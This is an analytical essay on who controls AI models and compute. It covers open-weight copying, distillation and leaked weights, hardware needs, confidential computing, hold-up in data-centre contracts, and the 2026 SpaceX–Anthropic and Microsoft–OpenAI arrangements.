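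*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) explains why copying matters more for AI than for older software. Much of what skilled people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't write it down. An experienced insurance adjuster can therefore apply her judgement to only one claim at a time. A model trained on her decisions stores something like that judgement in its weights, which can be copied even though people can't read them. A firm can then run as many copies as it has compute for, so the supply of chips, rather than her time, limits how much the knowledge can be used.

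Copying weakens an owner's control when users obtain the model, but it can strengthen that control when the owner obtains its users' knowledge.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop anyone from using that model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Moonshot can withhold its next model, but it cannot do to Kimi K3 what Anthropic did to its own models in June.

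How much a user gives up by relying on an open-weight model depends on how far it trails the best closed models. Epoch AI measured this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the best model in the world. The average lag was four months. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted a model as matching if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher.

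The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so four months probably understates the lag. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the data, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

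Epoch AI's earlier measure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The change is too small to show that the gap is widening, but Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes a bias in the other direction, since private testers often reach open models through outside hosts, which may be running degraded versions. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

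Kimi K3, released after the period Epoch AI measured, finished just behind the best closed models on many public tests. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a hacking test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies in which it did much worse. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

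The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get that performance from them. This matters for control because a security firm whose work a closed provider forbids might get more done with the weaker model. A firm that summarises contracts may not notice a lag of four months, or even eight, but a firm that defends networks against attackers who use the newest models would notice it very quickly.

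### Distillation and stolen weights

A developer that keeps its weights on its own machines, as under structured access, still sends out answers that a customer can use to train a copy of the model (distillation). The customer needs its own compute for this, and the copy learns only from the answers collected, so it usually imitates only some of the original model's abilities.

Developers reported large-scale distillation of their models in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was getting around OpenAI's restrictions to collect outputs for training. Both accusations come from competitors that want tighter controls on Chinese companies, and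 outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Distillation also happens outside China, as the dispute between OpenAI and xAI showed.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. If much of it does, the open models depend on the closed ones, and closed developers could widen the gap by getting better at finding and banning the accounts used for it. If only a little does, bans would enforce the developers' terms of service but have little effect on their competitors.

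Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, and the owner can't undo the theft. Two well-known leaks came from people who had legitimate access. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. A developer can sue whoever leaked a file, but it can't find every copy. A company that openly sells access to a stolen model is much easier to sue than a person running it in private.

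### A copied model still needs chips

The usual reply is that a model is useless without machines to run it, so control passes from the model's developer to whoever owns the inference hardware. This argument is strongest for very large models such as Kimi K3.

At the usual two bytes each, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill 5,600 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Moonshot trained the model to work with most of its weights rounded to half a byte. If all of them were that size, they would take up 1,400 GB, but some need more precision. The published files total about 1,560 GB, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The chips also need memory for the requests they are working on. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the instructions for running the model with a popular piece of free software, estimated before the files came out that at least 1,680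 GB would be needed.

Suppose an engineering consultancy with sixty staff owns one good server with four H100 chips. That is a serious machine for a firm of its size, but it holds less than a fifth of what the model needs:

| Machines | Memory | Share of the 1,680 GB minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's four H100s (80 GB each) | 320 GB | 19% |
| One server with eight H200s (141 GB each) | 1,128 GB | 67% |
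| Two servers with eight H200s each | 2,256 GB | 134% |
| One server with eight B300s (288 GB each) | 2,304 GB | 137% |

The firm could use two servers of H200s, the setup vLLM recommends for that chip. At an invented price of $35,000 a chip, the sixteen chips would cost $560,000 before power, cooling and staff. Renting them at an invented $3 per chip-hour would cost $48 an hour, or $120,000 a year for 2,500 office hours. The firm would probably rent, and would then depend on the chips' owner.

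A compute owner has little leverage over a firm that runs an open model on its chips. If the owner cuts the firm off, the firm can download the model files again over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours, then run the same model on someone else's chips. Its programs and tests need little or no change because the model is identical. The firm would lose a day or two of service, as long as somebody has sixteen suitable chips free, whereas a firm that loses a closed model may need months to rebuild its product around a different one.

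The firm might also pay a hosting company that already runs Kimi K3 and charges by the request. Many hosts can offer the same weights, so each is easy to replace. Moonshot AI keeps some control over hosts through its licence. Anyone can use the model internally for free, but a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The big clouds are far above that threshold. Moonshot could therefore refuse one of them and sue if it went ahead, but it would need a court to enforce the refusal, while a closed provider can switch off the account itself.

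Larger users are in a weaker position than the consultancy. Northflank, which sells hosting for such models, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use and has published no minimum. A business that serves millions of people would need many such clusters, and few companies that rent out chips could replace them at short notice.

Some enthusiasts think the hardware requirement is exaggerated, but an older server would be fast enough only for one patient person, not for sixty engineers. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so the rest can sit in cheaper, slower memory. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a proposal by another Hugging Face user, would run it on an older two-processor server with sixteen channels of ordinary memory and some help from a graphics chip. That kind of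 memory can move at most about 400 GB a second, and each token requires reading about 55 GB, so the processors alone could produce about seven tokens a second, shared among all users. In vLLM's tests, new Nvidia chips produced 118 tokens a second for each user.

Copying shifts power towards the owners of hardware but divides it among them. Any one owner can force the consultancy to move to another owner's hardware, but only most of them together, or a government that can command them, could force it to stop.

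### What a host can copy from its tenants

A customer that rents machines may store on them its clients' records, the prompts and instructions that make its product work, and the weights of models it has trained. A host with the technical ability to read these files could copy them without the customer losing them or noticing. A copy of the weights of a developer like Anthropic, which run in data centres belonging to its competitor Google, would be worth billions of dollars.

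Contracts and trade-secret law forbid cloud companies from copying their customers' models, and a company that did so would risk its whole business for one model. Model providers make similar promises about the data in customers' requests. OpenAI, for example, has said since March 2023 that it doesn't train its models on data that businesses send through its API unless they agree. Customers have to trust these promises because they can't inspect the provider's systems.

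Confidential computing tries to replace some of this trust with hardware. It shuts the host out of the customer's work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. The customer's program starts in a sealed part of the machine, and the chip computes a fingerprint of exactly what has started.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key and sends it to the customer. This proof, called attestation, shows that a genuine chip is running the customer's program in the sealed mode and that nobody has altered the program.
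4. Only then does the customer send the key that decrypts its data. The data stays encrypted whenever it leaves the sealed area, so the host's staff and the host's own control software see only scrambled numbers.

Nvidia has offered confidential computing on data-centre chips since the H100. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer, and the protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, which the host has. In 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. The manufacturers consider such physical attacks outside the technology's scope. Confidential computing probably protects a customer against a curious employee or a hacker who has broken into the cloud, but offers less protection against a host that deliberately tries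 to copy the customer's model or data.

Even perfect secrecy would leave the host free to evict the customer. The host supplies the electricity and the network connection, and its software decides which programs get processor time, so it can stop even a sealed program from running.

Confidential computing weakens the host's ability to observe its tenants, because the host can see little more than the size of a job and who is paying for it. The host could respond by refusing to offer confidential computing, and tenants that need secrecy would then have to look elsewhere.

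Developers can use confidential computing to keep a model's weights secret from whoever holds the machine it runs on. In April 2025, Google announced that customers would be able to run its Gemini models in their own data centres, with the weights protected in this way. If the key that decrypts a model's weights has to come from its developer, the developer can still withhold the model from a customer who owns the hardware.

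### When the owner learns the user's trade

A compute owner doesn't need a user's files if it can learn to do what the user does. It then loses less by cutting the user off, and the user has less to threaten it with in return.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model of a café chain to examine this shift. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't hand it over. A shopkeeper knows things that nobody at headquarters does, such as which customers will accept a substitute.

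In the model, headquarters and the two managers invest effort and then divide the earnings according to the Shapley value. Each receives the amount they add by joining the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join. In half of these orders a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone. In a third she joins last, after both headquarters and the other manager. In the remaining sixth she joins after headquarters but before the other manager.

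Suppose it costs a café manager $8,000 to learn her neighbourhood's tastes. That knowledge adds $12,000 to earnings if she works with headquarters, or $6,000 if she runs the café alone. If headquarters owns the café, she can't earn anything from the knowledge on her own. She expects half of the $12,000, and since $6,000 is less than the cost of learning, she doesn't learn. If she owns the café, she also gets half of the $6,000. Her share is then $9,000, so she learns. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, because the café is worth nothing to it without her knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that she should own the café as long as the knowledge stays in her head.

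AI changes this if it can turn her knowledge into something headquarters can hold. Sales records and transcripts of conversations with customers may let a model predict what the neighbourhood wants. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge, and the choice of owner depends on the earlier condition for central ownership, λ > 1 + 3α. In this example α, the share of the result she could achieve alone, is a half, so coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5.

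Headquarters also has to cope with all this information. In the last step of the model, it can handle only K of its N cafés at a time, and central ownership is more efficient if:

**λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))**

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can coordinate two cafés needs a λ above 6.2. If AI lets it coordinate eight, λ only needs to be above 1.6. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that all the managers are alike and that coordination multiplies effort by the same factor for two cafés as for ten.

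A model provider and its business customers fit the same pattern. A firm that reviews insurance claims with a rented model sends the provider its difficult cases and its staff's corrections. If the terms allow the provider to learn from them, it may eventually offer claims review itself. In the café model, though, the parties choose the ownership arrangement together at the start, so they can share the gains. A model provider may learn a customer's trade from its requests and give the customer nothing in return.

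Amazon has been in this position as the host of an online marketplace. Sellers needed its customers, and it could see from their records which products were worth copying. In 2020, the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon was using non-public data about independent sellers, such as their orders and revenues, to guide its own competing retail business. In 2022, Amazon committed not to use the data in that way, and the Commission closed the case without finding that it had broken the law.

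Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from inside retail companies. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the managers' job was to execute the plan, not to make one. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across the economy, companies that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger and more concentrated.

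These cases show that headquarters will take decisions away from managers when it has the information. They are weak evidence about AI because most of them predate it, and because national chains also grew for reasons that had little to do with information, such as bulk buying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people on the spot may still have an advantage in rare cases and sudden changes, and that laws may require human decisions. In the most direct test they mention, Anthropic had one of its models run a small shop, which failed to make a profit.

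### The case that AI spreads power instead

Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that knowledge may instead flow from headquarters to local managers. A franchise's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often works from a written manual. A restaurant owner with a capable AI model could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and then leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their economic model, but still expect coordination to favour the centre.

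Goldfarb also points to an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He expects AI to spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Both papers mention Altman's prediction of billion-dollar companies with a single employee, one as a sign of centralisation and the other as a sign of decentralisation.

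They can both be right, because people can make their own business decisions and still depend on a company that can shut them out. Goldfarb's examples of coordination without central command are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides online shops with software and payments. Any of the millions of sellers there could lose access to the platform. A café owner who uses a rented model to leave a franchise has replaced a franchisor with a model provider. She is better off if she can choose among several providers, and Goldfarb says his argument depends on this. He thinks competing developers and open models would limit how much power any platform could gather.

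### Where profit and power settle

If models are easy to copy, most of the profit may go to someone other than their developers. Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, argues that when a technology is hard to protect, the profit usually goes to whoever owns the scarce things needed to use it. For AI, he argues, these are chips and data centres in the short run, and later also private data and access to customers. He attributes a partly similar view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that power would concentrate in chips and compute if open-weight models displaced the labs.

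Researchers disagree about how long a compute shortage would last. Catalini thinks hardware shortages end on their own, because everyone can see them and high prices pay for new factories and data centres. Ide and Talamàs assume in their model that compute is abundant relative to people's time. If compute is that abundant, owning it would give little control over anyone. But new capacity takes years to build and demand has been growing, so an owner could have several years of scarcity in which to impose conditions.

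Catalini expects the labs to earn good money for as long as they stay ahead, particularly in fields such as cyber security, where customers will pay a great deal for a small advantage. To keep their position, the labs are also trying to secure their own chips and build products that customers find hard to leave. He warns that strict regulation could protect them too, if only the largest companies could afford to comply or if the law capped what open models may do. Catalini advocates open models, and he discusses the safety reasons for such rules rather briefly.

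Even if hardware owners take most of the profit, they gain little control over their customers as long as those customers can rent the same chips elsewhere at the same high price.

Catalini's best example is a warning to owners of hardware. He compares the labs to nineteenth-century railways, but a railway looks more like a data centre, because its tracks were expensive and its owner could close them to any shipper. In 1876, the Pennsylvania Railroad was the world's largest freight carrier, and Standard Oil supplied most of its oil traffic. When a company affiliated with the railroad started refining oil, Standard Oil's John D. Rockefeller demanded that it stop. The railroad refused, and Rockefeller moved his oil to competing lines. After a price war and a strike had drained the railroad's treasury, Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets. Within months, the railroad was paying Standard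 Oil 20 cents on every barrel of crude it carried, including barrels that belonged to Standard Oil's competitors.

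## Owners who depend on their users

An owner of compute can come to need its largest customer more than the customer needs it, as the Pennsylvania Railroad did. For example, a company that has borrowed billions of dollars to build a data centre for one tenant may not be able to afford to evict that tenant.

### Hold-up in both directions

Either side of a lease can exploit the other's dependence on it. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that a publisher rents for $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, spending $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day to pay for it. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to slightly more than that and the owner will accept. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000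 difference between the original rent and the next-best offer the appropriable quasi-rent.

The press owner can also do this to the publisher, by demanding more money when the publisher needs its pages the next day and no other press is free. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers, who can't wait, usually own their presses, while book publishers usually don't.

Oliver Williamson describes how partners come to depend on each other in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Before signing a contract, a developer can choose among several data-centre owners, and an owner among several developers. Once the owner has built the site and the developer has adapted its software to it, neither can replace the other cheaply. How much each stands to lose depends on how specific its investment is to the other. A building full of Nvidia chips would suit almost any developer,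 but one full of Amazon's own chips would suit far fewer. A developer that has spent a year rewriting its programs for Amazon's chips would also lose much of that work if it left.

Hold-up is better supported by theory than by evidence. Klein and colleagues' most famous example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a ten-year contract from 1919. They argue that Fisher exploited the contract by refusing to build its plants close to General Motors' factories, until General Motors took full ownership of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase's *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) disputes this, pointing out that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and that Fisher did build plants near General Motors' factories.

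There is better evidence that companies take precautions against hold-up. Paul Joskow examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electricity companies in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987). The two sides signed longer contracts when their investments were more specific to each other, for example when a power station stood next to the mine that supplied it.

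### How contracts divide the risk

Data-centre contracts use similar protections. Anthropic's largest ones require it to pay whether or not it uses the machines. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft on these terms. Neither side can cancel most of these contracts unless the other commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

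The minimum payment protects the owner if demand for compute collapses. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing warned that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. In return, the ban on cancelling protects Anthropic from losing its compute in a shortage. An owner bound by such a ban can credibly threaten its tenant only if it can accuse the tenant of a breach, so the clauses on acceptable use matter more than they would in a contract that either side could end at will.

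A notice period gives a tenant time to find other machines and an owner time to find another tenant. It also limits how much each can rely on the other. Under a three-year contract with 90 days' notice, the owner can be sure of only three months' rent.

A compute owner that holds shares in a developer also has less reason to cut it off, because the owner would bear part of the developer's losses. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion. If an owner held a tenth of a developer and cutting it off would reduce the developer's value by $50 billion, the owner would lose $5 billion on its shares as well as the developer's rent. Williamson compared such arrangements to an exchange of hostages, because each side holds something that the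 other would lose by breaking the relationship.

These shares give their owners very little direct say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's strategic business partners mainly hold a class of stock with no votes on ordinary matters. The founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the directors.

Smaller cloud companies are less able to withstand losing a customer. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of big technology companies, describes CoreWeave as heavily indebted and almost entirely dependent on customers such as Microsoft, with which it also competes. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's 2025 stock-market listing. CoreWeave could hardly have threatened to cut Microsoft off over its conduct.

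### Shortage and glut

A change in the market can reverse an owner's position even if the contract and the machines stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer rents a data centre for $100 million a month and earns $250 million a month from it before paying the rent. The site costs the owner $20 million a month to run, which it saves if the site is empty. The contract lets either side leave at once.

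| | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Time the owner needs to find a new tenant | 1 month | 6 months |
| Time the developer needs to find new machines | 6 months | 1 month |
| Monthly rent in any new deal | $110 million | $60 million |
| Effect of eviction on the owner over the first year | Gains $30 million | Loses $720 million |
| Effect of eviction on the developer over the first year | Loses $960 million | Gains $290 million |

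If the owner evicts the developer in the shortage, the owner loses $80 million in the empty month and then earns $10 million a month more for eleven months. The developer has nothing to sell for half a year. In the glut, the owner can't credibly threaten eviction because the developer would be better off somewhere else, and the developer could demand a lower rent. Over the year, the owner would prefer any rent above $40 million a month to an eviction, and the developer would rather stay than move at any rent below about $76 million. They would probably settle somewhere in between.

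Debt makes the owner's position in the glut much worse. If it owes its lenders $60 million a month, six empty months would leave it $360 million short. Even a new tenant paying $60 million a month would leave it only $40 million after running costs, so it would still fall $20 million short on each payment.

The shortage creates a different problem for an owner that wants control. The owner would make more money by evicting the developer, so the developer may expect to lose the site even if it complies, which gives it little reason to do so. The owner can make its promise not to evict a compliant developer more believable by first raising the rent to the market rate of $110 million. An eviction would then cost the owner $90 million for the empty month and the developer $840 million. A threat works best when carrying it out costs the owner something, but much less than it costs the user.

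Contracts can shift these losses. Requiring 90 days' notice would halve the developer's idle time in the shortage and reduce its loss in the year after the notice to $510 million. If the contract instead bound both sides for three more years, the owner couldn't evict the developer in a shortage, but in a glut the developer would pay $1.44 billion more than the market rate.

During a shortage, an owner can also punish a tenant without evicting it, by giving the next batch of chips to someone else. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers, which also sell competing models, might favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to capacity. Other suppliers may not be able to fill the gap quickly. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it uses several providers, but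 he distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that already has power and permits.

### The SpaceX and Anthropic lease

Anthropic's lease from SpaceX is the best-documented case of a developer renting from an owner who publicly reserved the right to judge its conduct. On 12 February 2026, Elon Musk posted that Anthropic's AI was biased against several groups, called this "misanthropic and evil", and told the company to fix it (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train Grok. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

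SpaceX, xAI's new owner, had spare machines. Colossus had reportedly run at less than half its capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres more than ten miles away, and that the site's mixture of chip generations added to the difficulty. The company had moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. Renting out Colossus 1 was therefore more attractive than keeping it. The analyst Antoine Chkaiban explains in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) that SpaceX had already paid for the building and chips, so most of the rent would be profit.

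Musk presented the lease as a judgement on Anthropic's character. He wrote that he was willing to rent the company the site after spending time with its senior staff and being impressed. He added that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make AI good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

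Probably no contract contains this condition. Roytburg found that it was missing from the press release and couldn't establish whether it was in the contract. Accounts of the two companies' later filings describe a right to cancel on 90 days' notice and mention no test of harm to humanity. SpaceX would hardly need such a test once it could cancel for any reason, unless it wanted to take the machines back without waiting 90 days. The test would also matter while the contract prevented cancellation.

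The length of the lease is also disputed. On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026, and that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The headline figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total for the full term. The next week, Musk wrote that SpaceX had not made a multi-year commitment. He described a 180-day lease that either side could afterwards cancel on 90 days' notice, and said the short term was SpaceX's idea. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but said SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce. Reuters noted that the filing didn't mention a six-month term.

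| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Musk | SpaceX may take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity |
| 20 May | SpaceX's filing | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029; either side may leave on 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk | 180 days, and then 90 days' notice by either side |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing | Up to $120.5 billion in total, into 2029; no cancellation before January and March 2027, and then 90 days' notice by either side |

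The three accounts of the exit terms give different dates for the earliest possible end of the original lease. If either side could give notice immediately, the lease could have ended in early August 2026. If Musk meant 180 days plus another 90, the earliest date was the end of January 2027. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) suggests a reading that reconciles most of these differences: Musk's six months consist of an initial three months and the 90 days' notice. In that case, the filing gave the notice period correctly but left out the initial period. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* calculated that the lease was worth about $45 billion over three years but at most $7.5 billion over six months.

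The companies later enlarged the deal and replaced these terms. According to Anthropic's filing, the monthly payment rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Infobae estimates that the contracts would end in late April and late June 2027 if either company gave notice on the first possible day. Until then, SpaceX has no ordinary right to evict Anthropic, so it could use the notice clause only to threaten eviction from spring 2027 onward.

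### Who needs whom

An estimate by PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, suggests that if SpaceX had evicted Anthropic in mid-2026, it would have cost the two companies about the same. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would have cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in spare capacity, rebuilt systems and slower service. SpaceX would have lost $3.75 billion in rent, at $1.25 billion a month, if the site had stood empty for three months. PitchBook's figure is an analyst's guess about a move that has not happened, and it predates the larger contracts.

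SpaceX depends on Anthropic for a large part of its revenue. Bloomberg's source identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An analyst quoted in *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's full payments would equal 25–28% of the revenue SpaceX forecast for the first quarter of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, say the danger for SpaceX is that its data centres last for years while its customer can leave in months. Anthropic was arranging alternatives, including up to two gigawatts of capacity using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, with the first half due by mid-2027.

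SpaceX has other customers, however. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If Google does want more compute, as Musk claims, SpaceX could fill at least part of the space Anthropic left.

On 11 November, an account on X circulated a summary of a meeting at which Anthropic had supposedly told analysts that it would not extend the lease beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) points out that SpaceX could use the machines for Grok or rent them to someone else. A week later, Musk said that Anthropic was very likely to stay and wanted much more capacity. An owner has a reason to sound relaxed about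 losing its largest tenant whether or not it is, because both the tenant and investors will hear what it says. By mid-November, nobody had reported a cancellation notice.

### Whether the lease changed Anthropic's conduct

No public evidence connects any change in Anthropic's conduct to the lease, apart from higher usage limits. The company used the new machines to double the five-hour limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, and to raise others, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). The higher limits show that Anthropic needed the compute, but not that Musk told it how to use it. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, it was obeying the American government.

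Musk had demanded in February that Anthropic fix Claude's supposed biases. Nobody has shown that it retrained Claude in response, and Musk had attacked the company before he had any machines to take away from it. In November he was still mocking its fears about superintelligence while renting machines to it. Anthropic continued to stress those fears, warning in its October prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports.

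The missing evidence counts for only a little, since Anthropic could have quietly avoided a decision that would annoy Musk. Musk also met Anthropic's staff before he agreed to the lease. If he rented only to companies he already approved of, he could have been satisfied with Anthropic's conduct without ever changing it.

Anthropic did accept one risk to its reputation that had nothing to do with Musk's opinions. Willison notes that the gas turbines powering Colossus at first ran without the permits that air-pollution law requires, and that credible reports linked the site to a rise in hospital admissions. Anthropic advertises its sense of responsibility, and Willison thought that renting the site made it look bad. He attributed the decision to the company's severe shortage of compute.

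### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had a stronger position than SpaceX at first, because it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. It invested much more in 2021 and 2023. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI got compute at a fraction of the usual cost, and Microsoft got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue.

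OpenAI came to need more compute than its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft provided. In June 2024, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could use Oracle's data centres as an extension of Microsoft's own cloud. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres with Oracle, the investment company SoftBank and others. The same day, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. Microsoft's cloud remained the only one through which outside developers could call OpenAI's models, and Microsoft kept its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue.

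The two companies then negotiated over OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, which was worth more to OpenAI than any one data centre. Investors including SoftBank had made billions of dollars of funding conditional on the change, and Microsoft could effectively block it. OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft, because its board could declare that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. That would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had also discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.

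Under the agreement of October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and allowed the conversion. It received about 27% of the new company and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim that it had reached AGI. In April 2026, the companies loosened the arrangement again by making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

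Microsoft therefore lost its exclusivity but kept OpenAI as a customer. Because it was short of capacity itself, it gave up less by letting OpenAI build elsewhere than it would have in a glut. It also obtained a minimum payment that would protect it if demand fell. OpenAI had first needed Microsoft for its machines, but by 2025 Microsoft's strongest hold on OpenAI was its power to veto the conversion, which an investor with no data centres could also have used.

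### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The best official account of such partnerships is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in January 2025. The FTC, which enforces competition law, ordered the companies in three partnerships to provide information: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers.

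The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' profits or revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, which the staff called circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion on condition that the developer spends $4 billion of it on machines that cost the cloud company $2 billion to provide. The cloud company then gets $5 billion of shares for a net outlay of $3 billion, and the developer builds its systems on that company's cloud.

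Developers also received discounted compute, and in return cloud companies could get access to the developers' intellectual property and to technical and business information that their competitors didn't have. The AI Now Institute says, for example, that Microsoft kept enough access to OpenAI's technology after January 2025 to learn how OpenAI and Oracle would manage the Stargate servers.

The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get compute and engineers. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and confidentiality limited what they could publish about each contract. Their evidence predates the agreements that freed OpenAI to use other clouds.

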